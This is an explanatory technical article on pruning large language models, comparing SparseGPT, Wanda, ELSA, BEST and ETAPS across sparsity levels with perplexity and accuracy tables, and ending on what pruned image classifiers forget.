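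To compare models with different baselines, it is best to divide the perplexity after pruning by the perplexity before, because equal ratios correspond to equal rises in the average loss per token. The following figures combine the OPT results with those of Su and Wang, who used the same amount and kind of calibration text. All are for SparseGPT with the 2:4 pattern:

| Model | Training text, in tokens | Dense perplexity | After pruning | Increase |
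|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | a few hundred billion | 10.86 | 14.20 | 31% |
| Llama 2 7B | about 2 trillion | 5.47 | 11.00 | 101% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 trillion | 6.14 | 16.33 | 166% |

The three models are about the same size, and the damage grows with the amount of training text. Unstructured pruning shows a similar gap. In *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026), removing half the weights raised perplexity by 19% in OPT-1.3B (from 14.61 to 17.43) and by 57% in Llama 3.2 3B (from 7.81 to 12.26). The Llama model is more than twice as large and should have been easier to prune if size were all that mattered.

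Other ways of compressing models show a similar pattern. When *GPTailor* removed 9 of the 32 layers from Llama 3 8B, the model kept a smaller share of its performance than Llama 2 7B had. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) found that rounding weights to a few bits does more damage the longer a model has trained, and less damage the larger it is. Its explanation, which might also apply to pruning, is that weights change a lot from step to step early in training, so a working network has to tolerate such changes. Late in training, the weights settle into narrow ranges, and rounding can push them outside those ranges.

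But the amount of training text cannot be the only cause, since the three families also differ in design and in how they split text into tokens. Pythia-12B was trained on about as much text as OPT, but in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, pruning it to 50% sparsity with SparseGPT raised its perplexity by 28%, from 8.59 to 11.02. The increase was only 10% for OPT-13B and 23% for Llama 2 13B, which was trained on far more text than either. OPT seems to be unusually easy to prune with SparseGPT, for reasons beyond its short training.

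Within a family, larger models are still damaged less by pruning, particularly at high sparsity. In Su and Wang's experiments at 70% sparsity, SparseGPT multiplied perplexity by 5.1 in Llama 2 7B, by 4.1 in the 13B model and by 2.8 in the 70B model. Average accuracy on seven tasks fell by 21, 19 and 8 percentage points, respectively.

The trend also has exceptions. For the original Llama models at 50% sparsity, the figures in *AutoAssumption* correspond to increases of 27% at 7 billion weights, 22% at 13 billion and 30% at 30 billion. In *UniPruning* (2025), the Qwen2.5 14B model had a perplexity of 9.57 after SparseGPT pruned it to the 2:4 pattern, worse than the 8.42 of the 7B model pruned the same way.

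SparseGPT's removal of half the weights in OPT-175B with almost no loss in performance is therefore a poor guide to how it affects a smaller model with much more training. Within a model family, pruning usually harms a larger model less than a smaller one, but size alone does not predict how many weights can be removed.

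## Why does Wanda do almost as well without changing any surviving weight?

Wanda, also from 2023, is simpler than SparseGPT and leaves every surviving weight at its trained value. Its name is short for "weights and activations", where activations are the numbers a layer receives as input. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, which introduced Wanda, tested it on LLaMA-7B, the smallest of Meta's original Llama models. Removing half the weights raised perplexity from 5.68 to 7.26 with Wanda, 7.22 with SparseGPT and 17.29 with magnitude pruning.

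### Outlier features

Wanda grew out of the discovery that a few input channels in large language models have values up to 20 times larger than those in other channels. Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) reported in *LLM.int8()* that these channels, now known as outlier features, made the usual methods of rounding a model's numbers to 8 bits break down in models with around 6.7 billion weights or more. In a text of 2,048 tokens, a model of that size produced about 150,000 of these large values, all in the same six channels. Setting those six channels to zero made perplexity 600 to 1,000% worse, although they held only about 0.1% of the inputs. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen channels made it about 0.1% worse.

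Suppose a neuron has two inputs, 20 and 1, with weights of 0.5 and 2. The smaller weight contributes 10 to the output and the larger one contributes 2, for a total of 12. Magnitude pruning deletes the smaller weight, which reduces the output to 2. Deleting the larger weight would have reduced the output only to 10. If the two inputs were about the same size, magnitude pruning would have removed the right weight.

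Outlier features, which affect most of the text, are easy to confuse with massive activations, which are far larger but occur in only a few tokens. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traced massive activations through the Llama and Qwen models and found that changes to a model's design could suppress them without making it worse at predicting text. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) found massive activations in 20 of 24 recent open models, but much smaller peaks in three of the four Qwen3.5 models tested. Extreme inputs therefore vary between models, so it is safer for a pruning method to measure them than to assume them.

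### The score in four lines of code

Wanda scores the weight from input $j$ to output $i$ as

$$
S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert
$$

Here $X_j$ lists the values of input $j$ over all the calibration tokens, and the double bars denote its norm, the square root of the sum of the squared values. With a single token, the two weights of the neuron above score 10 and 2, so Wanda deletes the one that scores 2, even though it is the larger weight. If every input had the same norm, Wanda would rank the weights as magnitude pruning does.

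Each weight competes only with the other weights that feed the same output. For 50% sparsity, Wanda deletes the lower-scoring half of every row, and for the 2:4 pattern it deletes the two lowest scores in every group of four. In Python, with the PyTorch library, this takes four lines:

```python
def wanda(W, X, sparsity):      # W: outputs x inputs, X: tokens x inputs
    score = W.abs() * X.norm(dim=0)
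    k = int(sparsity * W.shape[1])
    lowest = score.argsort(dim=1)[:, :k]
    return W.scatter(1, lowest, 0.0)
```

The first line computes the scores, and the second computes how many weights to delete per row. The third finds the lowest scores, and the fourth sets those weights to zero. Wanda prunes the layers from first to last, and measures each layer's inputs after pruning the earlier layers.

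### Optimal Brain Damage, one layer at a time

SparseGPT scores a weight as $w^2/[H^{-1}]_{jj}$, where $H$ is the table $XX^T$. The diagonal entries of $H$ are the squared norms $\lVert X_j \rVert^2$. Suppose we drop the off-diagonal entries, along with the small number that SparseGPT adds to the diagonal. Inverting the table then only means replacing each diagonal entry by its reciprocal, and the score becomes

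$$
\frac{w^2}{[H^{-1}]_{jj}} \;\rightarrow\; \frac{w^2}{1/\lVert X_j \rVert^2} = \left(|w| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert\right)^2
$$

This is the square of Wanda's score, so it puts the weights in the same order.

Le Cun and colleagues made the same simplification in 1989 when they ignored the cross terms of the Hessian, which gave each weight a saliency of $\tfrac{1}{2}hw^2$. If the error is the squared change in a layer's output, the curvature $h$ is $2\lVert X_j \rVert^2$, and the saliency is again $w^2\lVert X_j \rVert^2$. Wanda is therefore Optimal Brain Damage applied to the output of one layer instead of the error of the whole network.

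Ilin and Richtárik prove in *QK-Wanda* (2026) that the square of a weight's Wanda score equals the error added by deleting that weight alone, because the layer's error is exactly quadratic in its weights.

In the three-weight row from the earlier sections, the weights are 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and the diagonal of the Hessian is 1, 1 and 0.2. If that Hessian is $XX^T$, Wanda's scores are 1.0, 1.1 and 0.54. Wanda deletes the third weight, as Optimal Brain Damage does, and the error rises by 0.144. SparseGPT deletes the first weight instead, because it can raise the second weight to compensate. Wanda's score suits a method that makes no corrections, because it measures the damage from deleting a weight and leaving the others unchanged.

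### Results and speed

These are the perplexities at 50% sparsity in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*:

| Model | Dense | Magnitude | SparseGPT | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 5.68 | 17.29 | 7.22 | 7.26 |
| LLaMA-13B | 5.09 | 20.21 | 6.21 | 6.15 |
| LLaMA-30B | 4.77 | 7.54 | 5.31 | 5.24 |
| LLaMA-65B | 3.56 | 5.90 | 4.57 | 4.57 |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.12 | 14.89 | 6.51 | 6.42 |
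| Llama 2 13B | 4.57 | 6.37 | 5.63 | 5.56 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.12 | 4.98 | 3.98 | 3.98 |

When half the weights of the LLaMA and Llama 2 models were removed in no fixed pattern, the perplexities of Wanda and SparseGPT differed by at most 0.09. Their average accuracies on seven tasks were also close. LLaMA-7B scored 59.99% before pruning, 54.94% after SparseGPT, 54.21% after Wanda and 46.94% after magnitude pruning. SparseGPT did better on the older OPT models, with a perplexity of 17.44 against Wanda's 19.12 on the 1.3-billion-weight version, though the gap was smaller in larger versions. With the 2:4 pattern, SparseGPT had the lower perplexity on LLaMA-7B (11.00 against 11.53) and Wanda had the lower perplexity on Llama 2 70B (5.16 against 5.40).

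The Wanda paper also tested four older scores, most of them designed for BERT, based on how sensitive the training loss is to each weight. Pruning LLaMA-7B with these scores gave perplexities between 89 and 349, far worse than magnitude pruning. This may be because the loss gradients are close to zero in a trained network.

Wanda computes its scores quickly because it needs no matrix inverse. This took 0.54 seconds for LLaMA-7B, compared with 203 seconds for SparseGPT, and 5.6 seconds for LLaMA-65B, compared with nearly 23 minutes. These times exclude running the calibration text through the model, which both methods require. When Su and Wang timed the entire process on Llama 2 7B, Wanda took 1.75 minutes and SparseGPT took 4.76. The three-minute difference matters mainly when a model has to be pruned repeatedly, for example during training.

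Wanda also needs less calibration data. Cutting the calibration set from 128 passages to one raised the perplexity of the pruned Llama 2 7B from 6.45 to 6.53 with Wanda, but from 6.53 to 8.63 with SparseGPT. Wanda estimates only one number for each input, whereas SparseGPT estimates one for every pair of inputs.

### What magnitude pruning gets wrong

Wanda differs from magnitude pruning both in its score and in which weights it compares with each other. To separate the two, its inventors pruned half of LLaMA-7B with every combination, making no corrections:

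| Weights compared with each other | Magnitude | SparseGPT's score | Wanda's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights in the layer | 17.29 | 7.91 | 7.95 |
| Weights from the same 128 inputs | 16.82 | 8.02 | 8.12 |
| Weights to the same output | 13.41 | 7.41 | 7.26 |
| Weights from the same input | 8.86 | 8.86 | 8.86 |

The last row best shows why magnitude pruning does badly. Weights that share an input also share its norm, so all three scores rank them by size alone and select the same ones for deletion. Pruning within these groups needs no input data, yet it lowers the perplexity of magnitude pruning from 17.29 to 8.86. Size is therefore a good guide among weights that receive the same input, and the damage comes from comparing weights whose inputs have very different norms.

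When magnitude pruning ranks a whole layer together, it can delete most of the weights on an outlier feature if they are small. Removing only the smaller half of the weights on each input prevents this. It also keeps half the weights on inputs that hardly matter, which may explain why Wanda's usual grouping does better still, with a perplexity of 7.26. Within that grouping, the input norms alone lower perplexity from 13.41 to 7.26.

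It is less obvious why Wanda should remove the same fraction of weights from each output. Removing the lowest-scoring weights in the whole layer minimizes the sum of their individual costs, but it gave a higher perplexity, 7.95. The difference was larger in OPT-2.7B, where perplexity was 22.66 when the whole layer was ranked together and 14.22 when each output was ranked separately. Perhaps ranking the whole layer together removes too many weights from outputs whose weights are all fairly small, even though later layers need those outputs too. Language models may be unusual here, since ranking the whole layer together worked slightly better in two image classifiers.

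### When corrections start to matter

The Wanda paper also tests whether correcting the surviving weights, as SparseGPT does, improves Wanda. On LLaMA-7B at 50% sparsity, the correction raised perplexity from 7.26 to 7.32. With the 2:4 pattern, it lowered perplexity slightly, from 11.53 to 10.89. At 70% sparsity, perplexity fell from 84.50 to 29.65, which is more than five times the dense model's 5.68.

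Corrections can also help at 50% sparsity if the mask is worse. SparseGPT compares weights from 128 inputs at a time. With that grouping, its score gives a perplexity of 8.02 without corrections, and the full method, which includes them, reaches 7.22. With Wanda's score and the same grouping, corrections lower perplexity from 8.12 to 7.26. Comparing the weights that feed one output gives about the same perplexity without corrections, so at this sparsity a better grouping can largely replace them.

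The three-weight row suggests why corrections matter more as sparsity rises. When Wanda deletes only the third weight, no correction can help, because the third input is unrelated to the other two. If it has to delete two weights, it also deletes the first, and the error rises to 0.644. Raising the second weight would reduce the error to 0.239. At low sparsity, a method can mostly delete weights that carry little signal, but at higher sparsity it also has to delete some that carry a lot, and then it helps if other weights can compensate.

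In Llama 2 7B, perplexity at 60% sparsity was 9.58 with SparseGPT and 9.71 with Wanda. At 70%, Su and Wang measured 27.68 with SparseGPT and 72.58 with Wanda. They also measured the error in one attention layer of this model, where SparseGPT's error was about two-thirds of Wanda's at both sparsities. At least in that layer, SparseGPT's corrections to the surviving weights were already reducing the error at 60% sparsity, where they made little difference to perplexity.

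The gap between Wanda and SparseGPT appears at lower sparsity in the more heavily trained Llama 3 8B. Su and Wang report perplexities of 15.23 with SparseGPT and 23.34 with Wanda at 60% sparsity, and 40.48 and 123.78 at 70%. In Llama 2 70B, the two methods were still fairly close at 70%, at 9.34 and 10.59. Wanda's near tie with SparseGPT therefore depends on moderate sparsity, though it holds at higher sparsity in a very large model.

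### Are there working subnetworks inside the dense model?

From these results, *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* concludes that language models contain effective sparse subnetworks that are "exact", meaning that a subset of the original weights works well without even small changes to its values. Neither SparseGPT nor retraining could have shown this, because both change the surviving weights.

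The best evidence comes from the largest models. Llama 2 70B averaged 67.08% on the seven tasks before pruning and 67.03% after Wanda removed half its weights. However, the subnetwork is clearly worse at predicting text. Its perplexity is 28% higher than the dense model's, about the same proportional rise as in LLaMA-7B. Wanda collapses at 70% sparsity, but an exact subnetwork of that size could still exist, since Wanda scores each weight separately and doesn't search for the best combination.

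Wagner and colleagues used Wanda to remove half the weights of Llama 3 8B, then adjusted the rest block by block. The adjustment lowered perplexity from 9.14 to 7.68 and raised average accuracy from 56.61% to 58.22%. In larger models, such adjustments also narrowed the gap between simple and sophisticated ways of choosing which weights to remove. The claim of exact subnetworks therefore holds in a modest sense. At 50% sparsity, a subset of the original weights is usable without changes, but the same connections can do considerably better with new values.

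### A large sparse model or a small dense one?

Someone who can afford only 7 billion non-zero weights could prune half of a 13-billion-weight model or simply use a dense one with 7 billion. This table compares models pruned to 50% by Wanda with the next smaller dense model in the same family:

| Sparse model | Dense model | Accuracy, sparse and dense | Perplexity, sparse and dense |
|---|---|---|---|
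| LLaMA-13B | LLaMA-7B | 59.33%, 59.99% | 6.15, 5.68 |
| LLaMA-30B | LLaMA-13B | 63.60%, 62.59% | 5.24, 5.09 |
| LLaMA-65B | LLaMA-30B | 66.67%, 65.38% | 4.57, 4.77 |
| Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 7B | 60.83%, 59.71% | 5.56, 5.12 |

The sparse model has higher accuracy in three of the four pairs but lower perplexity in only one. That one result is doubtful because the perplexity of 4.77 for the dense LLaMA-30B looks too high. If it were correct, SparseGPT would have raised the model's perplexity by 11%, but the figures in *AutoAssumption* show a 30% increase, which would put the dense model nearer 4.1.

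The larger sparse models had a clearer lead on MMLU, a test of exam questions in many subjects, when the prompt included five worked examples. The sparse Llama 2 13B scored 55.01% and the dense 7B model 52.08%. With the 2:4 pattern, the smaller dense model had the higher average accuracy on the seven tasks in all four pairs. At 80% sparsity, the pruned models did much worse than the smaller dense models. The best perplexity was 25.86, from SparseGPT on Llama 2 70B, compared with 5.12 for the dense 7B model. The pruned 70B model still had twice as many non-zero weights as the dense 7B model.

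A newer pruning method does better on perplexity. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) found that a large pruned model had lower perplexity than a small dense one in both pairs it compared, which came from the OPT and Qwen2.5 families.

These comparisons all start from finished models and leave out the training that the larger model needed. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) included it in *Small LLMs*. They trained a model with 8 billion weights on 200 billion tokens, removed half the weights in its layers with Wanda, and trained the rest on another 50 billion tokens. The pruned model reached a perplexity of 8.37 and an average accuracy of 68.1%, against 8.57 and 67.2% for a model of the same size trained from scratch on the same 250 billion tokens. With the 2:4 pattern, the pruned model had the worse perplexity, at 9.15 against 8.60. Starting with a larger model therefore helped a little, but only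 when Wanda could put the zeros anywhere.

### Uneven layers and uneven rows

Wanda removes the same share of weights from every layer and every row, but several later methods relax one of these constraints. OWL (outlier weighed layerwise sparsity) lets the share vary between layers. *F-WANDA* (2026) argues that pruning every row equally limits performance on tasks that depend on stored knowledge. It uses one backward pass to estimate how strongly each output affects the training loss, then sets each row's share accordingly.

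Ilin and Richtárik focus on two weight tables in each attention layer, which produce numbers called queries and keys. The model multiplies these together to determine which tokens to draw on. Their method, QK-Wanda, scores a query weight partly by the size of the keys, and a key weight partly by the size of the queries. In tests that pruned only these two tables, QK-Wanda reduced the error in the query-key products by an average of 60% at 50% sparsity. At 80% sparsity, it lowered the perplexity of Llama 2 70B by 20.3% compared with Wanda. But in Llama 3.1 70B, perplexity was substantially higher than with Wanda, even though the error in the products was lower.

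Removing the same fraction of weights from each output can remove very different fractions of its signal. Suppose four weights contribute 10, 8, 0.1 and 0.1 to one output, and four others contribute 5, 5, 4 and 4 to another. Deleting the two smallest contributions to each reduces the first output by about 1% and the second by 44%. *The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar imbalance in pruned language models, where some rows lost over half of their output magnitude and others less than a tenth.

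An AI agent noticed this imbalance while examining the layers' outputs to find out why the researchers' own pruning method kept failing. It then proposed a correction of about ten lines of code that adjusts the surviving weights to restore the balance across rows and columns. Applied after Wanda or a related method, the correction lowered perplexity by 18 to 50% in five models with 125 million to 9 billion weights. It achieved 92% of the improvement from computing the best possible correction for each layer.

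## How far can language models be pruned if training continues?

One-shot methods usually break down between 60% and 70% sparsity. SparseGPT raises the perplexity of Llama 2 7B from 5.47 to 26.0 at 70% sparsity and to about 1,500 at 90%. Image classifiers had lost 90% of their weights with little harm, but only with retraining, which most researchers thought too expensive for language models. The collapse may mean that a language model needs more than 30% of its weights, or that good sparse models exist but quick methods can't find them. Three papers from 2025 and 2026 tested this by training the model while pruning it.

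### The trouble with matching one layer at a time

Lee, Jang and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Unseen Frontier* that SparseGPT and many later methods struggle at high sparsity because they use layer-wise reconstruction, which tries to make each pruned layer reproduce its old outputs. Once most of the weights are gone, adjusting the rest can't reproduce those outputs exactly, and the errors build up from layer to layer. The methods also prune layers in sequence, so early layers can't adjust when later ones lose weights. And the old outputs may be the wrong target, because the best sparse model might reach the same predictions through different intermediate outputs.

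Lee and colleagues compared the two goals by pruning the small model OPT-125M to 90% sparsity. They used 4,096 training steps each time and varied the amount of text from 256 to about 32,000 passages. With few passages, reconstruction worked better than training the model to predict the next token. As the amount of text grew, reconstruction soon stopped improving, while next-token prediction continued to improve.

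The case against local targets is weaker at lower sparsity. Wagner and colleagues adjusted Llama 3 8B block by block at 50% sparsity, and this worked as well as retraining with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights across the whole model. LoRA needed 64 times as much text and took 19 hours instead of 1.4. When they instead matched each weight matrix separately, the matrices fitted their targets about as well as before, but the errors grew much larger as they passed through the model.

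### ELSA trains a dense copy and a sparse copy

Lee and colleagues' own method, ELSA, minimises the model's error at predicting text, subject to a limit on the number of non-zero weights. Gradient training can't enforce such a limit directly, because it changes weights a little at a time and a deletion is a jump. ELSA uses a standard technique called ADMM (the alternating direction method of multipliers), which splits the problem in two. It keeps a dense copy of the weights, $x$, and a sparse copy, $z$, which always has the required number of zeros. A third list, $u$, adds up the differences between them. ELSA then repeats three steps:

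1. Train $x$ to predict text, with a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert x - z + u \rVert^2$ that pulls it towards $z - u$.
2. Compute $x + u$, set its least important entries to zero, and store the result as the new $z$.
3. Add the remaining difference, $x - z$, to $u$.

Suppose a weight of 0.3 is among the least important, so its entry in $z$ is 0 and its entry in $u$ becomes 0.3. The next round of training then pulls the weight towards −0.3. If the model doesn't need the weight, it soon reaches zero. If training keeps pushing it back up, $u$ grows, and $x + u$ may become large enough for the weight to be restored in $z$. ELSA can therefore reverse a deletion, which SparseGPT and Wanda cannot. At 70% sparsity and above, $\lambda$ starts at zero and rises gradually, so the dense copy has time to adapt.

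ELSA scores the importance of each entry by multiplying its squared value by an estimate of its curvature, much as Optimal Brain Damage does. In Llama 3.2 3B at 90% sparsity, this gave a perplexity of 48.69 on web text, compared with 65.41 using magnitude alone.

When Llama 2 7B was pruned to 90% sparsity, ELSA reached a perplexity of 26.97, while the best layer-wise method in the comparison reached 248.8. Much of that gain comes from the training itself. Lee and colleagues also pruned the model once with Wanda and then retrained it on as much text as ELSA used, which lowered its perplexity from about 20,000 to 42.40. At 50% sparsity, ELSA did slightly worse than SparseGPT, with a perplexity of 7.50 compared with 7.01.

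### BEST returns to the saliency of 1989

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (September 2026), by four of the five researchers who developed ELSA, presents a simpler method called BEST. It trains the model in the ordinary way, without a second copy of the weights, and deletes more weights every 40 steps. It chooses them by their Optimal Brain Damage saliency, which is half the curvature times the squared weight.

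The curvature comes almost free from Adam, the optimiser that turns gradients into weight changes. Adam already keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient. At every step it multiplies the old average by 0.999 and adds 0.001 times the new squared gradient. If $\hat{v}_i$ is this average for weight $w_i$, with a small correction for its starting value, the score is

$$
s_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\hat{v}_i\,w_i^2
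$$

Near the end of training, a weight's average gradient is close to zero, but its gradients from separate batches of text are not. Suppose two batches give one weight gradients of 3 and −3, and another 0.1 and −0.1. Both pairs average to zero, but their average squares are 9 and 0.01. For a well-trained model that predicts probabilities, the average squared gradients approximate the curvature of the loss, so the loss curves much more sharply along the first weight. If both weights are 0.5, their scores are 1.125 and 0.00125. In tests on OPT-125M, recomputing the average squares from up to 2,048 fresh samples gave no consistent improvement over Adam's figures.

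BEST applies a single threshold to the scores of all prunable weights, so some layers can lose far more weights than others. SparseGPT and Wanda can't do this, because their scores measure damage to one layer's output but not how much that layer matters. Magnitude also works poorly with a single threshold, because typical weight sizes differ between parts of the model. In OPT-125M at 70% sparsity, a single threshold on magnitude nearly emptied some of the attention tables. At 90% sparsity, switching from separate thresholds to a single one raised perplexity from 47.62 to 54.79 with magnitude but lowered it slightly, from 44.49 to 43.84, with BEST's score.

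The third ingredient is a gradual schedule. After $t$ steps of a pruning phase that lasts $T$ steps, the sparsity is

$$
S_t = S_{\text{final}}\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{t}{T}\right)^3\right]
$$

Pruning takes up the first 2,000 of 4,000 training steps. With a target of 90%, sparsity reaches 52% after 500 steps, 79% after 1,000 and 89% after 1,500. This schedule makes the easy deletions quickly and gives the model more time to recover from each later one. The mask then stays fixed for the last 2,000 steps. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight change, rises over the first 400 steps and then declines. For Llama 2 7B, its peak is ten times as high at 95% and 99% sparsity as at 70%, because the surviving weights have to change more.

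### Results up to 99%

These are perplexities on Wikipedia text for Llama 2 7B. In the columns marked "retrained", the researchers pruned the model in one step and then trained the survivors on as much text as BEST used:

| Sparsity | Wanda | SparseGPT | Magnitude, retrained | Wanda, retrained | SparseGPT, retrained | BEST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 69.9 | 26.0 | 7.72 | 8.06 | 7.74 | 7.52 |
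| 90% | 9,313 | 1,514 | 13.18 | 15.61 | 13.41 | 11.60 |
| 95% | 14,000 | 5,619 | 20.52 | 21.87 | 18.75 | 13.48 |
| 99% | 640,000 | no valid result | 50.40 | 44.52 | 35.53 | 19.67 |

At 70% sparsity, which weights are removed hardly matters once the model has been retrained. The magnitude-pruned model had a perplexity of about 44,000 before retraining, but afterward its perplexity was within 0.2 of BEST and lower than Wanda's. Wagner and colleagues found the same with much lighter adjustment. With the 2:4 pattern, Qwen2.5 72B had a perplexity of 226 after magnitude pruning and 5.99 after Wanda, but adjusting the pruned models block by block lowered these to 5.93 and 5.86, respectively.

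At 95% sparsity, the gaps between methods are wide, and they are wider in Llama 2 13B. In that model, retrained magnitude pruning has a perplexity of 45.48, compared with 16.25 for retrained SparseGPT and 12.72 for BEST.

BEST outperforms the other methods by combining a better score with a better schedule, and a further test helps to separate their effects. When the researchers used BEST's score to delete 90% of Llama 2 7B's weights in a single step and then retrained, perplexity was 14.11, slightly worse than with retrained magnitude pruning. BEST's lead at this sparsity therefore comes from pruning gradually. At 99%, pruning in a single step gave a perplexity of about 28.4, much better than the other retrained methods but much worse than the 19.67 from BEST's gradual schedule, so both the score and the schedule helped. At 70%, the schedule changed perplexity by only 0.01.

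A model with 99% of its layer weights removed can still predict text, but much less accurately than the dense model. Its perplexity is 3.6 times the dense model's, and its average accuracy on seven multiple-choice tasks is 37.8%, compared with 59.7% for the dense model and about 36% for random guessing. With 70% of the weights removed, perplexity rises by only two points, but accuracy still drops to 52.1%.

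A very sparse model is smaller and faster to run. Stored in Macko and Boža's sparse format, Llama 2 7B at 95% sparsity took 2.19 GB instead of 13.6 GB, and generated 176 tokens a second instead of 54 on a consumer graphics card.

### ETAPS and the price of training

Training every weight takes a lot of memory, because the optimiser stores extra numbers for each one, and ELSA adds its own lists. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely*, from October 2026, introduced ETAPS, a method that needs less memory. It freezes the original weights and trains corrections to only a few of them, at most 80 million of the 6.5 billion prunable weights in Llama 2 7B. It prunes in 32 stages, scoring each weight by its absolute value times the average size of its gradient. After each stage, it moves corrections from deleted weights to the remaining weights with the largest gradients. The training periods between stages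 grow from 8 steps to 248, so the model has the most time to recover when it has the fewest weights left.

ETAPS pruned Llama 2 7B to 90% sparsity in 1.66 hours on one GPU. At the same sparsity, ELSA used 3.24 GPU-hours across four GPUs and needed five times as much memory for its weights, optimiser and other stored values.

The training budgets explain much of the difference between the published results:

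| Method | Training text, in tokens | 70% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELSA | 67 million | 13.20 | 26.97 | 38.91 | 55.94 |
| ETAPS | 67 million | 10.99 | 20.98 | 28.56 | 46.13 |
| BEST | 67 million | 12.58 | 18.84 | 24.34 | 41.05 |
| BEST | 524 million | 7.52 | 11.60 | 13.48 | 19.67 |

With equal training budgets, ETAPS does best at 70% sparsity and BEST does best at the higher sparsities, though their results come from different papers. The ETAPS paper's run of ELSA got 33.22 at 95% instead of 38.91, so small gaps between papers mean little. At 70%, simple magnitude pruning followed by retraining on 524 million tokens beats all three methods trained on 67 million.

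The kind of training text may matter as well as the amount. The dense Llama 2 7B predicts Wikipedia better than general web text (perplexity 5.47 against 7.26). After ETAPS pruned it to 90% sparsity while training on web text alone, it predicted web text better (17.39 against 20.98 for Wikipedia). The larger BEST run trained on a more varied collection, and its model still predicted Wikipedia better.

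Even the larger BEST run used less than 0.03% as much text as the model's original training. It took 10.3 hours on four data-centre GPUs, whereas SparseGPT took 15 minutes on one.

### Whose limit is it?

ETAPS can also be run without its corrections, which separates the effect of choosing which weights to keep from the effect of training them. It still deletes weights in stages, guided by gradients of the model's true error, but the remaining weights keep their original values. In Llama 2 7B, this gave a perplexity of 22.5 at 70% sparsity, better than SparseGPT even with its weight updates. At 90% sparsity, the perplexity was 463, compared with 20.98 with the corrections on.

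The 70% barrier therefore belongs partly to the layer-wise methods, since a better choice among the same weights does less damage. By 90%, none of these methods finds a subset of the original weights that works well as it stands. The surviving connections can nevertheless support a working model once training gives them new values. (Whether such a model still computes in the same way as the original is a separate question.)

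Gradual pruning matters for the same reason. In the ETAPS experiments, deleting all the pruned weights at the start and then training the same number of corrections gave slightly lower perplexity than gradual pruning did at 50% sparsity (6.54 against 6.66), but much higher perplexity at 90% (34.17 against 20.98). Pruning in four stages lowered the perplexity at 90% to 22.04. The choice of which weights to delete also mattered more as sparsity rose. Replacing ETAPS's score with magnitude alone, and changing nothing else, raised perplexity by less than 1% at 50% sparsity but by more than half at 90%.

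No one has yet found how far the model itself can be pruned. Between the two BEST runs, perplexity at 99% sparsity fell from 41.05 to 19.67 with more and better text, and there is no sign that the improvement stops at 524 million tokens.

### Compared with a dense model of the same size

*Hidden in Plain Sight* compares two large sparse models with smaller dense ones. OPT-1.3B with 90.5% of its weights removed had a perplexity of 25.23, compared with 27.60 for the dense OPT-125M. Qwen2.5 1.5B at 67% sparsity had a perplexity of 12.03, compared with 12.87 for the dense 0.5B model. The paper calls the margin narrow, and neither sparse model reaches 99% sparsity.

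Some of the heavily pruned large models in these papers did worse than small dense models with about as many weights or fewer. BEST pruned Qwen2.5 32B to 95% sparsity, which leaves about 1.6 billion weights, and its perplexity was 12.98. The dense 0.5B model does slightly better with a third as many weights. At 99% sparsity, with about 320 million weights left, the perplexity was 21.85. ETAPS pruned Llama 2 70B to 90% sparsity, which leaves about 6.8 billion non-zero weights, roughly as many as in the dense 7B model, but its perplexity was 11.69 against the dense model's 5.47. Anyone who already has a good small dense model would do better to use it than to prune a large one this far.

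The comparison somewhat favors the small dense models, because they were fully trained at their final size, while the sparse ones were trained only briefly after pruning. In *The Journey Matters*, Jin, Humayun and colleagues (2025) instead pruned models during their original training, removing 20 to 80% of the weights. The final error depended on the average number of weights over training, so a sparse model matched a dense one with more weights than the sparse model had at the end, if both trained on the same amount of text. The best schedules started pruning after a quarter of the training computation and finished after three-quarters. *Scaling Laws for Sparsely-Connected Foundation Models* (2023) found that the best sparsity for a model of a given final size rises with the length of training.

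More training also reduces the benefit of starting from a large model. Xu and colleagues used Wanda to remove half of a model's weights, then retrained it on 50 billion tokens. It reached a perplexity of 8.37, while a model of the same size trained from random weights on the same tokens reached 10.66. They tested higher pruning ratios only by removing whole layers or channels. In those tests, the advantage over a random start shrank as they removed more, and it had almost vanished at 81%.

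## What do pruned language models lose that perplexity does not show?

Most of the results so far are perplexities, which average over every token in a text. Suppose one token in a hundred is a name or number that decides whether an answer is right, and pruning cuts the model's probability for the correct token from 0.9 to 0.1. If the other predictions stay the same, perplexity rises by only 2.2%, for example from 6.00 to 6.13, but the model gets most of those answers wrong.

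A pruned model may fail at a task because pruning destroyed the knowledge or skill the task needs, or because the model still has the skill but no longer uses it properly. In the second case, a better prompt or a small change in how the model generates text might fix the failure, whereas lost knowledge has to be relearned through new training.

### Unusual images

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, looked behind the average accuracy of image classifiers. They trained 30 copies of ResNet50 at each of several sparsities, using gradual magnitude pruning, and compared them with 30 dense copies on about 50,000 test images in 1,000 categories:

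| Sparsity | Accuracy | Categories affected | Images affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.68% | | |
| 30% | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |

A category counts as affected if pruning changed its accuracy significantly more or less than it changed overall accuracy. An image counts as affected if the pruned networks' most common answer differs from the dense networks'.

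The figures at 30% sparsity may be little more than chance. At the significance level that Hooker and colleagues used, about 50 of 1,000 categories would pass the test even if pruning had no effect. Even rounding the weights to 16 bits, which left accuracy almost unchanged, affected 2,019 images. At 90% sparsity, the figures are far too large to be chance. Overall accuracy fell by only four percentage points, but the answer changed on one image in ten.

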